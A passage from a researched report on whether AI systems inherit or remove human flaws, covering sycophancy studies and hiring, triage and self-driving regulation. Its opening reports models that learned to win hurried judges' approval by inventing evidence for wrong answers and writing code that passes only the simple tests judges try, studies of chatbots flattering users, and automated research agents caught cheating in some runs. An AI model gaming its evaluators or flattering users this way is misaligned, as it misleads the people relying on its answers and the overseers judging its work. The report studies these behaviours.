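| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, but people approved of them more often. In the first row, the judges did worse than chance. The reading model had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests judges tended to try, even when it failed more thorough ones.

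The models learned to produce answers that hurried raters accept, rather than copying the raters' haste. Because this flaw differs from the raters' own, comparing the models' errors with the raters' errors could miss it.

The judges had strict time limits and would presumably have caught more mistakes with an hour per question. The programming model was also trained without human ratings. The researchers rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how people check code. This reward matched the judges' verdicts almost as well as the judges agreed with each other.

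### Approval from chatbots and from people

None of these studies compares an assistant's candour with that of a human adviser. Cheng and colleagues did, using 11 models that they tested between March and August 2025, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The peer-reviewed version of their study (2026) reports three tests:

- **Requests for advice.** Human replies approved of what the person had done or planned in 39 percent of cases. The models' approval rate was 48 points higher on average.
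- **Posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.** In all 2,000 posts the community had blamed the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.
- **Statements about harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature.** The models approved in 47 percent of cases.

According to Stanford Report (2026), the main result was that models endorsed users 49 percent more often than humans did. This seems to mean percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

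That figure is zero because the researchers kept only posts where the verdict went against the writer. A model that guessed would side with the writer half the time, so we can't tell from the 51 percent alone whether the cause is flattery or poor moral judgment. The advice test has a better baseline, but it leaves out replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, which made up most of a typical model's replies.

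The human replies came from popular Reddit comments and professional columnists. These writers have little reason to spare a stranger's feelings, and a friend might have approved much more often. The study therefore shows that chatbots were less candid than these writers, but not how they compare with the friends they may replace.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how flattery affects users. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Those who talked to the flattering version felt 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in a conflict, 50 percent of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the rest.

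The experiment had no neutral adviser, so some of the difference may come from the critical version making people feel guiltier. People still rated the flattering version's answers 9 percent higher and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. A company that trained its model on those ratings would reward the advice that made people less likely to apologise.

### What models learn before anyone rates them

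Sycophancy could come from pretraining as well as from human ratings. In pretraining, the first stage of training, models learn to imitate text that contains plenty of human bias. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the two sources for 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences an estimate.

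Researchers took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instruction data, which are examples of requests with suitable answers. They trained each model on each set and repeated this three times with different random settings. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models trained on the same instruction data, which suggests that the biases came more from pretraining than from the instruction data.

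The resemblance was weak, however. On a scale where 1 means clearly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. But they studied instruction data rather than preference training and did not measure flattery, so their results show only that pretraining is a plausible source of sycophancy.

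*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers tested 13 versions of models from five families, from pretraining to release, and found two behaviours with different origins.

The first is deferring to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every pretrained model already did this, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Giving more weight to a professor is reasonable, but trust doesn't explain the whole effect, because merely mentioning option B produced at least half of it.

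The second form of flattery is giving up a correct answer when the user objects. Pretrained models mostly kept their answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". All the later versions changed their answers more often, and the released ones changed more than half of the answers they had been least confident in. If the user named a different answer, several models switched almost every time, even when they had been nearly certain.

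Preference training cannot be the only cause of this second behaviour, because the behaviour appeared as soon as the models had learned to imitate sample answers, before any preference training. Preference training then made it less common in the Tülu 3 family but more common in OLMo 2. These were fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so larger assistants may differ.

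Ratings can still make a large difference. Each of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o involved new training after pretraining, and the April update made the model noticeably more sycophantic than the previous version. What the model learned in pretraining can hardly explain such a sudden change.

### Penalties, release tests and automated researchers

One remedy is to change the reward by adding a penalty for agreeing with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change that stops preference training from increasing sycophancy. In the 55 percent example, a penalty of 0.20 would cancel the agreeable answer's advantage and keep its share at 50 percent.

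To apply the penalty, developers need software that detects when the user is wrong and when an answer agrees with them. The model may then learn subtler ways to agree that the software misses. The penalty also doesn't remove any sycophancy the model had before preference training.

Better ratings would help too, but adding more raters who share a preference cannot remove it. Sharma and colleagues instead put a request for truthful answers in front of each conversation before the reward model scored it, and the answers it then selected were less sycophantic. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over bad behaviour even if users liked the model.

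AI systems have also started to develop remedies themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, one of which was giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. For sycophancy they worked on a small model, Qwen3.5-2B. The procedure was as follows:

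1. Five agents read earlier research and proposed training methods. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use test questions.
2. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor.
3. Separate software scored the result on three to five safety tests and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.
4. The agents saw one another's scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

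For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise, which suggests that a company should use more than one measure of sycophancy.

The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviours for which people had submitted ideas. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 percent of the agents' runs and excluded those runs.

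The approach may work on much stronger models. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, and the trained model scored close to the released model on the ten behaviours. This is a demanding comparison because the released model had gone through Anthropic's full training, but it covers only those ten behaviours.

A method that works for one form of sycophancy may not work for others. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, examined three forms in 948 situations involving social pressure. The outputs looked so similar that software given only the text identified the form correctly 57.8 percent of the time, but inside the model the three were completely distinct. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the research literature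 and criticised the field for not studying how people perceive the answers.

The agents in the August study worked on cases where a user's belief conflicts with the truth. But someone asking whether they treated a friend badly may have made no factual mistake, so training a model to stick to facts might not make its advice more candid. Cheng and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, but their questions are public, so developers could put them to newer models and compare the answers with the same human replies.

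## What existing rules require a deployer to prove

Academics, journalists, insurers and companies that sell or use AI chose to make most of the comparisons between AI systems and people described so far. New York City, the European Union, Britain and the United States also have rules that require evidence from these companies. Only Britain's rules, which are not yet fully in force, make human performance the general standard.

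### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's own judgment in hiring and promotion. The city has enforced it since 5 July 2023. According to N'dure, in *NYC Local Law 144*, an employer that uses such a tool must:

1. have an independent auditor test it for bias every year
2. publish a summary of the results on its website
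3. tell applicants at least 10 business days before using it on them.

In its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the research institute Data & Society calls the law one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of algorithms.

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often.

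If a tool advances 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has met its duty under this law, although applicants could use the figure in a discrimination suit.

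The ratio compares groups of applicants with each other, not the tool with the recruiters it replaced. Suppose two companies buy the same tool:

| Who decides | Women advanced | Men advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters at company A | 20% | 40% | 0.50 |
| Recruiters at company B | 38% | 40% | 0.95 |
| The tool, at either company | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |

The tool halves the gap between men and women at company A and makes it five times as large at company B, but both companies publish the same figure, 0.75.

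The hiring data that Li and colleagues analysed show how much this can matter. For Black and Hispanic applicants compared with everyone else, the impact ratio works out at about 0.69 for the recruiters and 0.29 for the standard model. An audit of the model would report its low ratio, but nobody reading it would learn that the recruiters had done better. (The law uses narrower racial categories, so the official figures would differ.)

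The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool chose well. Li and colleagues' exploring model favoured Black and Hispanic applicants so strongly that everyone else would have a low ratio, about 0.47. Yet by the study's estimates, the model's interviews led to a hire far more often than the recruiters' did.

The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, so they would not test for the age and disability discrimination alleged in *Mobley v. Workday*.

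### Few audits and weak enforcement

Many employers publish nothing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Employers without a published report did not necessarily break the law. They may not use such a tool, or may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition, and an outsider cannot tell which.

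The city has had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. According to the comptroller's notice, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled to spot violations, particularly when employers did not disclose that they used AI. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's team found 17 possible violations in a review of 32 companies, while the department had found one.

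The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department also poorly reviewed the bias audits that employers did publish, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

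### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and the triage of emergency patients. Content moderation and chat assistants used for general advice are not on the list. Cars fall under separate vehicle-approval rules, so Tesla had to show regulators at least equal safety overall.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed under its own name, rather than on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A hospital that buys triage software is a deployer, but an employer that trains its own screening model is both a deployer and a provider.

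Two articles deal most directly with inherited flaws:

- **Article 10 covers data.** Providers must examine their data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors, in the wording reproduced by activeMind.legal.
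- **Article 15 covers accuracy.** A system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently. The provider must declare that level, and the measure behind it, in the instructions for use, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute.

Whether hiring records are free of errors depends on what they are supposed to represent. A prejudiced rejection accurately records what the recruiter decided, but it is wrong as a record of who would do the job well. Article 10 requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data measure, which could expose this problem. It also ties data quality to the system's intended purpose, so a provider that describes its product as predicting recruiters' choices can justify its data more easily than one that says it finds the best applicants.

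Article 15 leaves a similar gap because a provider could declare a triage model's agreement with nurses as its accuracy. A hospital would learn nothing from that figure about the patients both had missed. The Act requires the European Commission to encourage better benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, so later standards may be more specific. But neither article requires a comparison with the nurses or recruiters whose work the system takes over.

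For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, providers check their own compliance before selling a system, without an outside assessor. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private organisations must also assess how a system will affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. A private employer screening job applicants usually does not have to make this assessment.

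### A later start for the AI Act's duties

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The rules for Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier, on 27 July (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). The new dates are:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
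|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to two causes: the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late, and so were the national bodies that are supposed to supervise those companies.

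Systems already in use may be exempt for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system that reaches the market before its start date has to meet the new duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A résumé screener sold in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt indefinitely if its maker doesn't change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

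Another amendment makes it easier to look for bias. An employer needs to know applicants' ethnicity to check whether its software treats ethnic groups differently, but EU privacy law tightly restricts the use of such data. The old text made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to deployers and to other kinds of AI, under strict conditions. Companies must first consider whether synthetic or anonymised data would work, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

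They also may not give anyone else access to the data, which could make it difficult to bring in the kind of independent auditor New York requires. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the exception does not oblige anyone to look for bias, so a deployer that would rather not know can choose not to check.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers cars that drive without a person monitoring them, so it excludes supervised systems like Tesla's. It requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and Britain's roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

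The Department for Transport published a draft in June 2026 in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The paper gives the usual rationale about tired, distracted and drunk drivers. It also states that human error contributed to 88 percent of recorded collisions in 2020, a British counterpart to the 94 percent figure. Unlike the American critical reason, this figure treats error as a contributory factor that may be one of several.

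The choice of standard makes a large difference. Suppose careful and competent drivers cover 90 percent of all miles and crash once per million miles, while everyone else crashes 11 times per million. The average is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 crashes per million miles.

An automated car with 1.5 crashes per million miles would crash 25 percent less often than the average driver but 50 percent more often than careful drivers. It would meet a standard based on the average driver but fail the British standard.

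An MP quoted in Westminster Brief's *Connected Automated Vehicles* raised this problem about Waymo's crash figures. The department likewise concludes from the figures only that Waymo's cars do better than the average driver.

### Judging behaviour instead of crash rates

The department proposes to judge how the car drives. *Automated vehicles* sets out ten principles, covering areas like control of the vehicle, hazards, weather and emergency services. Two government agencies have already adapted the framework driving examiners use for people so that they can assess automated cars in pilot schemes.

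This approach can catch habits that rarely cause crashes. Under principle 1, a self-driving car should obey traffic law, including speed limits and signs. A car that rolled through every stop sign at an empty junction would fall short of this principle even if it never crashed, as would one that exceeded the speed limit to keep up with traffic, the function at issue in the European dispute. Principle 6 calls on cars to avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, so fewer injuries among passengers should not make up for more among cyclists.

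Principle 10 comes closest to addressing inherited flaws. When a safety assessment relies on data from human drivers, those drivers should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and "follow traffic rules". Read literally, this applies to the evidence that a car is safe, not to the recordings its software learned from, so a company could train the software on ordinary drivers as long as it tested it against careful ones.

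Suitable drivers may be hard to find. By Elluswamy's figure, 199 out of 200 Tesla drivers would not qualify if judged by how they drive at stop signs. For some rules, then, "careful and competent driver" describes how people ought to drive more than it describes any driver who can be observed.

The draft contains no numerical target, although some respondents had asked for one, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department gives three main reasons:

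1. British trials are too small to produce statistically meaningful crash rates in the near future.
2. A fair benchmark is hard to set, because risk varies between types of road and some police forces' collision records are unreliable.
3. Crash figures arrive after the cars are on the road, too late for the decision to authorise them.

Waymo's figures support the first reason. Human drivers in the American cities where it operates had 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is lower. Careful drivers presumably crash less often, so showing that a fleet beats them would take more miles.

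The department judges cars by their behaviour and assumes that those which behave like careful drivers will also be as safe as careful drivers. But software can behave well in every situation an examiner thinks of and still have a new flaw, like the Waymos that stopped correctly for school buses and then drove around them. The Act deals with this partly through monitoring, and the transport secretary must publish a yearly report on how the authorised fleet has performed, including whether it meets the Act's two aims.

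Some respondents to an earlier consultation considered the standard too low for machines that can react faster than people. Industry respondents replied that no one had defined a higher standard or worked out how to measure it. The department sided with industry, partly to match a proposed United Nations regulation with nearly the same wording.

### Where the British principles stand

The principles are still a draft. The consultation ran until September 2026, and the government planned to put the final version to Parliament in 2027 (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). Both Houses must approve it before the transport secretary can use the Act to authorise any self-driving car. In December 2025, Lightwood expected the whole Act to be in operation in the second half of 2027 (*Driverless Vehicles*).

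MPs debated the rules again on 25 November 2026. Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, reports that the Institute of the Motor Industry complained that the draft sets no requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate these cars. A badly aligned camera could invalidate any test the car passed before it was sold.

### Evidence for advertising claims in the United States

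Under American consumer-protection law, a company's duty to have evidence depends on what it claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive marketing, and it expects an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about any product, including an AI system, before making it.

The FTC applied this rule to a claim about bias in its case against IntelliVision Technologies, which sells facial recognition software. IntelliVision had advertised that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". In a December 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for either claim. The agency also alleged that IntelliVision had falsely claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces.

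IntelliVision settled, so no court decided whether the software was biased. The commissioners approved the final order by five votes to none in January 2025. It has these main terms:

- The company may not misrepresent how accurate its software is, or how well it works for people of different sexes, ethnicities and skin tones.
- It may not make any claim about accuracy or lack of bias unless it has, and relies on, competent and reliable testing.
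- It has to keep records of its tests. The order lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*.

The FTC continued to police accuracy claims after its leadership changed in 2025. That year it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, although testing had found it 53 percent accurate on general text. The final order requires Workado to have evidence for such claims. In December 2025 the agency set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, after the White House asked it to review orders that might burden AI innovation. The Rytr order concerned customers' ability to write fake reviews with the tool, so setting it aside did not loosen the rule that advertising claims need evidence.

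Under this rule, a company that advertises a comparison with people must be able to support it. "Ten times safer" than human drivers is an objective claim, and so is a promise that software is less biased than recruiters. But many deployment rationales are literally true without any comparative testing. FactoryFix can say that a computer does not get tired without running an experiment. Customers may infer that the computer also lacks other human flaws. The FTC can act on misleading implications as well as explicit statements, but it would have to show that customers would reasonably understand the advertisement that way.

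The rule requires evidence only from companies that make claims. A hospital that installs triage software because its managers believe nurses are inconsistent has advertised nothing, so the rule does not require it to test that belief.

### The four sets of rules compared

| Rules | What a company must measure | Compared with | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity | The group with the highest rate | Before use, then every year | The public, in a summary |
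| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Accuracy, and possible biases in the data | No required human baseline | Before sale or use, with monitoring afterwards | Customers see the declared accuracy; regulators can request more |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act (principles still in draft) | Driving behaviour, then the fleet's safety | Careful and competent human drivers | Before authorisation, then every year | The government first; the public through a yearly report |
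| US advertising law | Whatever the company objectively claims | Whomever the claim mentions | Before making the claim | Often nobody outside the company, unless the FTC investigates |

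## The argument over requiring proof that the human flaw is gone

Neither New York City nor the EU requires proof that hiring software is less biased than the recruiters it replaces. Whether the law should require such proof depends partly on how hard it is to get. Engineers can test for some flaws in a day, but measuring others takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

### Why a company should have to show it

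The rationale for deploying an AI system is a factual claim, such as that recruiters are prejudiced and a program is not, and people who make factual claims normally have to support them. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that even critics of AI tend not to ask for this support. Debates about fairness, explanations and misuse usually assume that the system works. Audits of hiring tools, for example, rarely mention whether the tool can predict who will do the job well. People can weigh a product's benefits against its harms if it works, but Raji and colleagues argue that a product that doesn't work should not be on the market.

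"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" draws on a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies and identifies 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm. Some systems attempted impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others were badly built, broke down in use, or could not do what their sellers claimed. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. The collection can't show how often such failures happen, because it leaves out the systems that worked. It also predates today's language models.

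A common reply is that people are biased too, and nobody can look inside their heads either. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, reject this comparison. An organisation seldom leaves hiring, lending or admissions to one person's judgment. It has rules, several people take part, and those affected can often ask for reasons or object. These protections exist because individuals are unreliable, and replacing the individual with software can remove the protections too. On this view, a company should compare its software with the whole process it replaces, and it owes the people affected a justification because the stakes for them are high.

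The company also usually has the best evidence. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, noted in 2026 that public federal crash reports lack the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. But companies don't always have the data a test requires. The data Workday handed over in the *Mobley* case contain no ages. A duty of proof would therefore need rules on collecting sensitive data, such as the EU's new exception for detecting bias.

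### When many employers use one system

If many employers use the same prejudiced software, an applicant could face the same prejudice at each of them. Researchers call this shared use of software algorithmic monoculture. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that the more components such systems share, the more often the same people will lose out.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues tested this in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) with 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random players, so the models learned to favour people who resembled those staff.

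Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants. The resulting impact ratio of 0.90 is above the usual warning level of 0.8. In 10.6 percent of the positions with enough data, however, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to explain by chance, even though the vendor had tried to remove such gaps from every model. These positions received 26 percent of Black applicants' applications.

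The models also often rejected the same people. Among those who applied for four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation, as did 4 percent of those who applied for ten. If each application had independently had the average 41.8 percent chance of rejection, the figures would have been about 3 percent and 0.02 percent. A more careful baseline, using each position's own rejection rate, also predicted significantly fewer people with no recommendation than there were.

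This does not prove that the models shared errors, because some applicants may have been unsuited to every job they tried, and the data contain no independent measure of their ability. Bommasani and colleagues point out that in the experiment by Kline and colleagues, rejections across 108 large employers matched what chance would predict. But Kline's team had made its fictitious applicants about equally appealing, so there were few weak candidates for everyone to reject. That may partly explain why the two datasets differ.

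Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that more people are excluded when employers share one hiring system than when they use separate ones. If the numbers of jobs and applicants are fixed, the same number of people end up without work in both cases. An applicant who comes second at one employer can come first at the next, since the winner has left the pool. Recruiters also share errors, such as overrating attractive people and underrating those with foreign accents. Hedden and Raghavan find no general reason to expect a shared system to shut out a whole social group more often than separate systems would.

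They take the loss of information more seriously. In their simulations, employers with separate, imperfect estimates of 1,000 candidates hired better people than employers that all relied on one estimate. A shared system that averaged all the separate estimates did best, but may be impractical to build. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes a related problem, in which an algorithm is more accurate for each employer considered alone but lowers the overall quality of decisions when employers share it.

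Their main argument is about how many people lose out, while a duty of proof is more about whether the right people do. If a shared model wrongly marks down applicants with a certain disability, those applicants lose out at every employer that uses it. Sharing also makes proof less work, since one good test of a model can serve all its users, but each job has to be tested separately, because the average across all the pymetrics jobs hid the gaps.

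### The cost of waiting

While a company gathers proof, people go on making the errors that the system was supposed to prevent. The best-known estimate of this cost comes from RAND, an American research institute. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, documented a model of future road deaths, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of its scenarios:

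| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| First sold to consumers | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars cover 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars become about 90 percent safer than people by 2035. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast the cars spread and improve, how much people drive, and how much safer ordinary cars become. Early release saved more lives over the long term in every scenario and over the near term in most.

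The model assumes that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road, and that they are 10 percent safer than people on the day of release, which is what a duty of proof would require a company to establish. It therefore compares a low safety standard with a high one, and is little help in judging whether to release cars whose safety nobody knows. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached either standard. Kalra, whose husband ran a self-driving company at the time, also warned that a backlash after an early crash could halt the industry. She thought the right standard probably lay between the two.

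The number of deaths a delay causes depends on whether it also sets back later adoption. About 32,700 people died on American roads in 2013. If self-driving cars covered 1 percent of all miles and were 10 percent safer than human drivers, a year without them would mean about 33 more deaths. But if the delay pushed back the technology's whole spread by a year, the total loss by 2070 would equal the lives the cars would have saved in the final year. With the cars covering 80 percent of miles by then and 90 percent safer than human drivers, that is about 23,600 lives, assuming the same amount of traffic as in 2013. Capping the fleet for a year to collect evidence would lead to close to 33 more deaths if companies could catch up afterwards, and close to 23,600 if they couldn't.

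### Software that is easier to inspect

Another argument against demanding proof in advance is that errors in software are easier to find and correct than errors in people. Hedden and Raghavan, citing work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect when hiring depends on one algorithm's ranking instead of on many separate judgments.

Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to score 1,000 past applicants with 495 models, a test that would be impossible with recruiters, and obtained full results for 939. Each of these applicants was recommended by at least 52 models, so none was rejected by all of them. Algorithms can also be corrected quickly. When Obermeyer and colleagues changed the target of the health-cost algorithm, the measured bias fell by 84 percent.

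However, hospitals were already using that algorithm widely when outsiders discovered the problem. Bommasani and colleagues needed the vendor's cooperation, and they worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data. Software that is easy to inspect still has to be inspected for anyone to benefit. Because inspection is easy, a duty to inspect would be less of a burden, which weakens the case against having one.

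### Better overall, with the flaw still there

A stronger objection is that a system may keep the named flaw and still be worth using. Suppose nurses miss a larger share of emergencies among Black patients than among white patients, and a hospital can choose between two systems:

| | Missed emergencies, Black patients | Missed emergencies, white patients |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| System A | 2.0% | 1.5% |
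| System B | 3.9% | 1.0% |

System A leaves the ratio between the groups unchanged, so a rule that the bias must be gone would bar the hospital from using it. Black patients would then suffer twice as many missed emergencies as they would with System A. Nearly all the benefit of System B goes to white patients, but if a fifth of the emergency patients are Black, its overall rate of missed emergencies is slightly lower than System A's, at 1.58 percent against 1.60.

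The law could require the hospital to measure the flaw and publish the result alongside the overall error rate, without requiring the flaw to be zero. The hospital could then choose A and say truthfully that it misses fewer emergencies in both groups, but could not claim to have removed the bias.

### 275 million miles or 299 stop signs

Whether a duty of proof is practical depends on how rare the error is. As Kalra and Paddock showed in *Driving to Safety* (2016), simple arithmetic gives the minimum amount of driving. If a car has a probability F of failing in any one mile, its chance of covering n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than F, a tester needs enough miles to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

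n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F).

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The 275-million-mile test is the shortest version because it allows no deaths. With one death, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Showing that cars are 20 percent safer than people, with 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, takes about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same 100 cars.

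Fleets have grown since then. Waymo's cars drove about 200 million miles without a driver in the year to June 2026, and at that rate they cover 275 million miles in less than a year and a half. But they drive those miles on public roads with passengers, so evidence about deaths can come from a release but can't realistically be required before it.

Other claims need far less:

| Claim to test | Minimum evidence |
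|---|---|
| The car rolls through fewer than 1 in 100 stop signs | 299 stop signs with no rolling stop |
| A changed name does not shift the interview rate by 2 points | About 2,900 pairs of applications |
| The car has no more reported crashes than people | 1.6 million miles with no crash |
| The car causes no more reported injuries than people | 3.9 million miles with no injury |
| The car causes no more deaths than people | 275 million miles with no death |

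The first row uses the same formula with F at 1 percent. The stop signs in the test have to include some at empty junctions. The 2,900 pairs in the second row give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point gap if changing the name alters 15 percent of decisions, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B. Software can process that many pairs quickly, so it is hard to see why an employer should be allowed to skip this test.

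Passing a name test is not enough, though. The pymetrics games contained no names to change, so such a test would have found nothing. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues more broadly that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people, which also depends on the organisation using it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warns that some failures appear only in real use.

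### Measuring the named flaw against people

Several researchers have proposed requirements that fall between full proof and none. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators and auditors to measure racial gaps for each position, which would test for the flaw itself instead of relying on an average. The calculation is easy once the data exist, but it doesn't work for positions with few applicants. The researchers had to exclude positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race. Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms. Correcting for this reduced the share of positions that appeared to disadvantage Black applicants from 17.6 percent to 10.6 percent.

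The result then needs a human baseline. Kalra and Paddock call the safety of human drivers a critical benchmark, and Britain has written a human benchmark into law. The outcome can depend on which people and cases are used in the comparison. Raji and colleagues describe Microsoft's 2018 claim that its software translated Chinese into English as accurately as people. Outside researchers found that the claim did not hold when judges could see the surrounding sentences, or when the human translations came from experts.

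For cars, a human baseline needs careful adjustment for location and crash severity, as Waymo does, and it goes out of date. American road deaths, for example, fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. For hiring or triage, the main cost is paying people to judge the same cases as the software. A company has to do this before it switches to the software, because once recruiters stop making decisions, there is no new human record to compare with.

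### A standard that the old judges did not set

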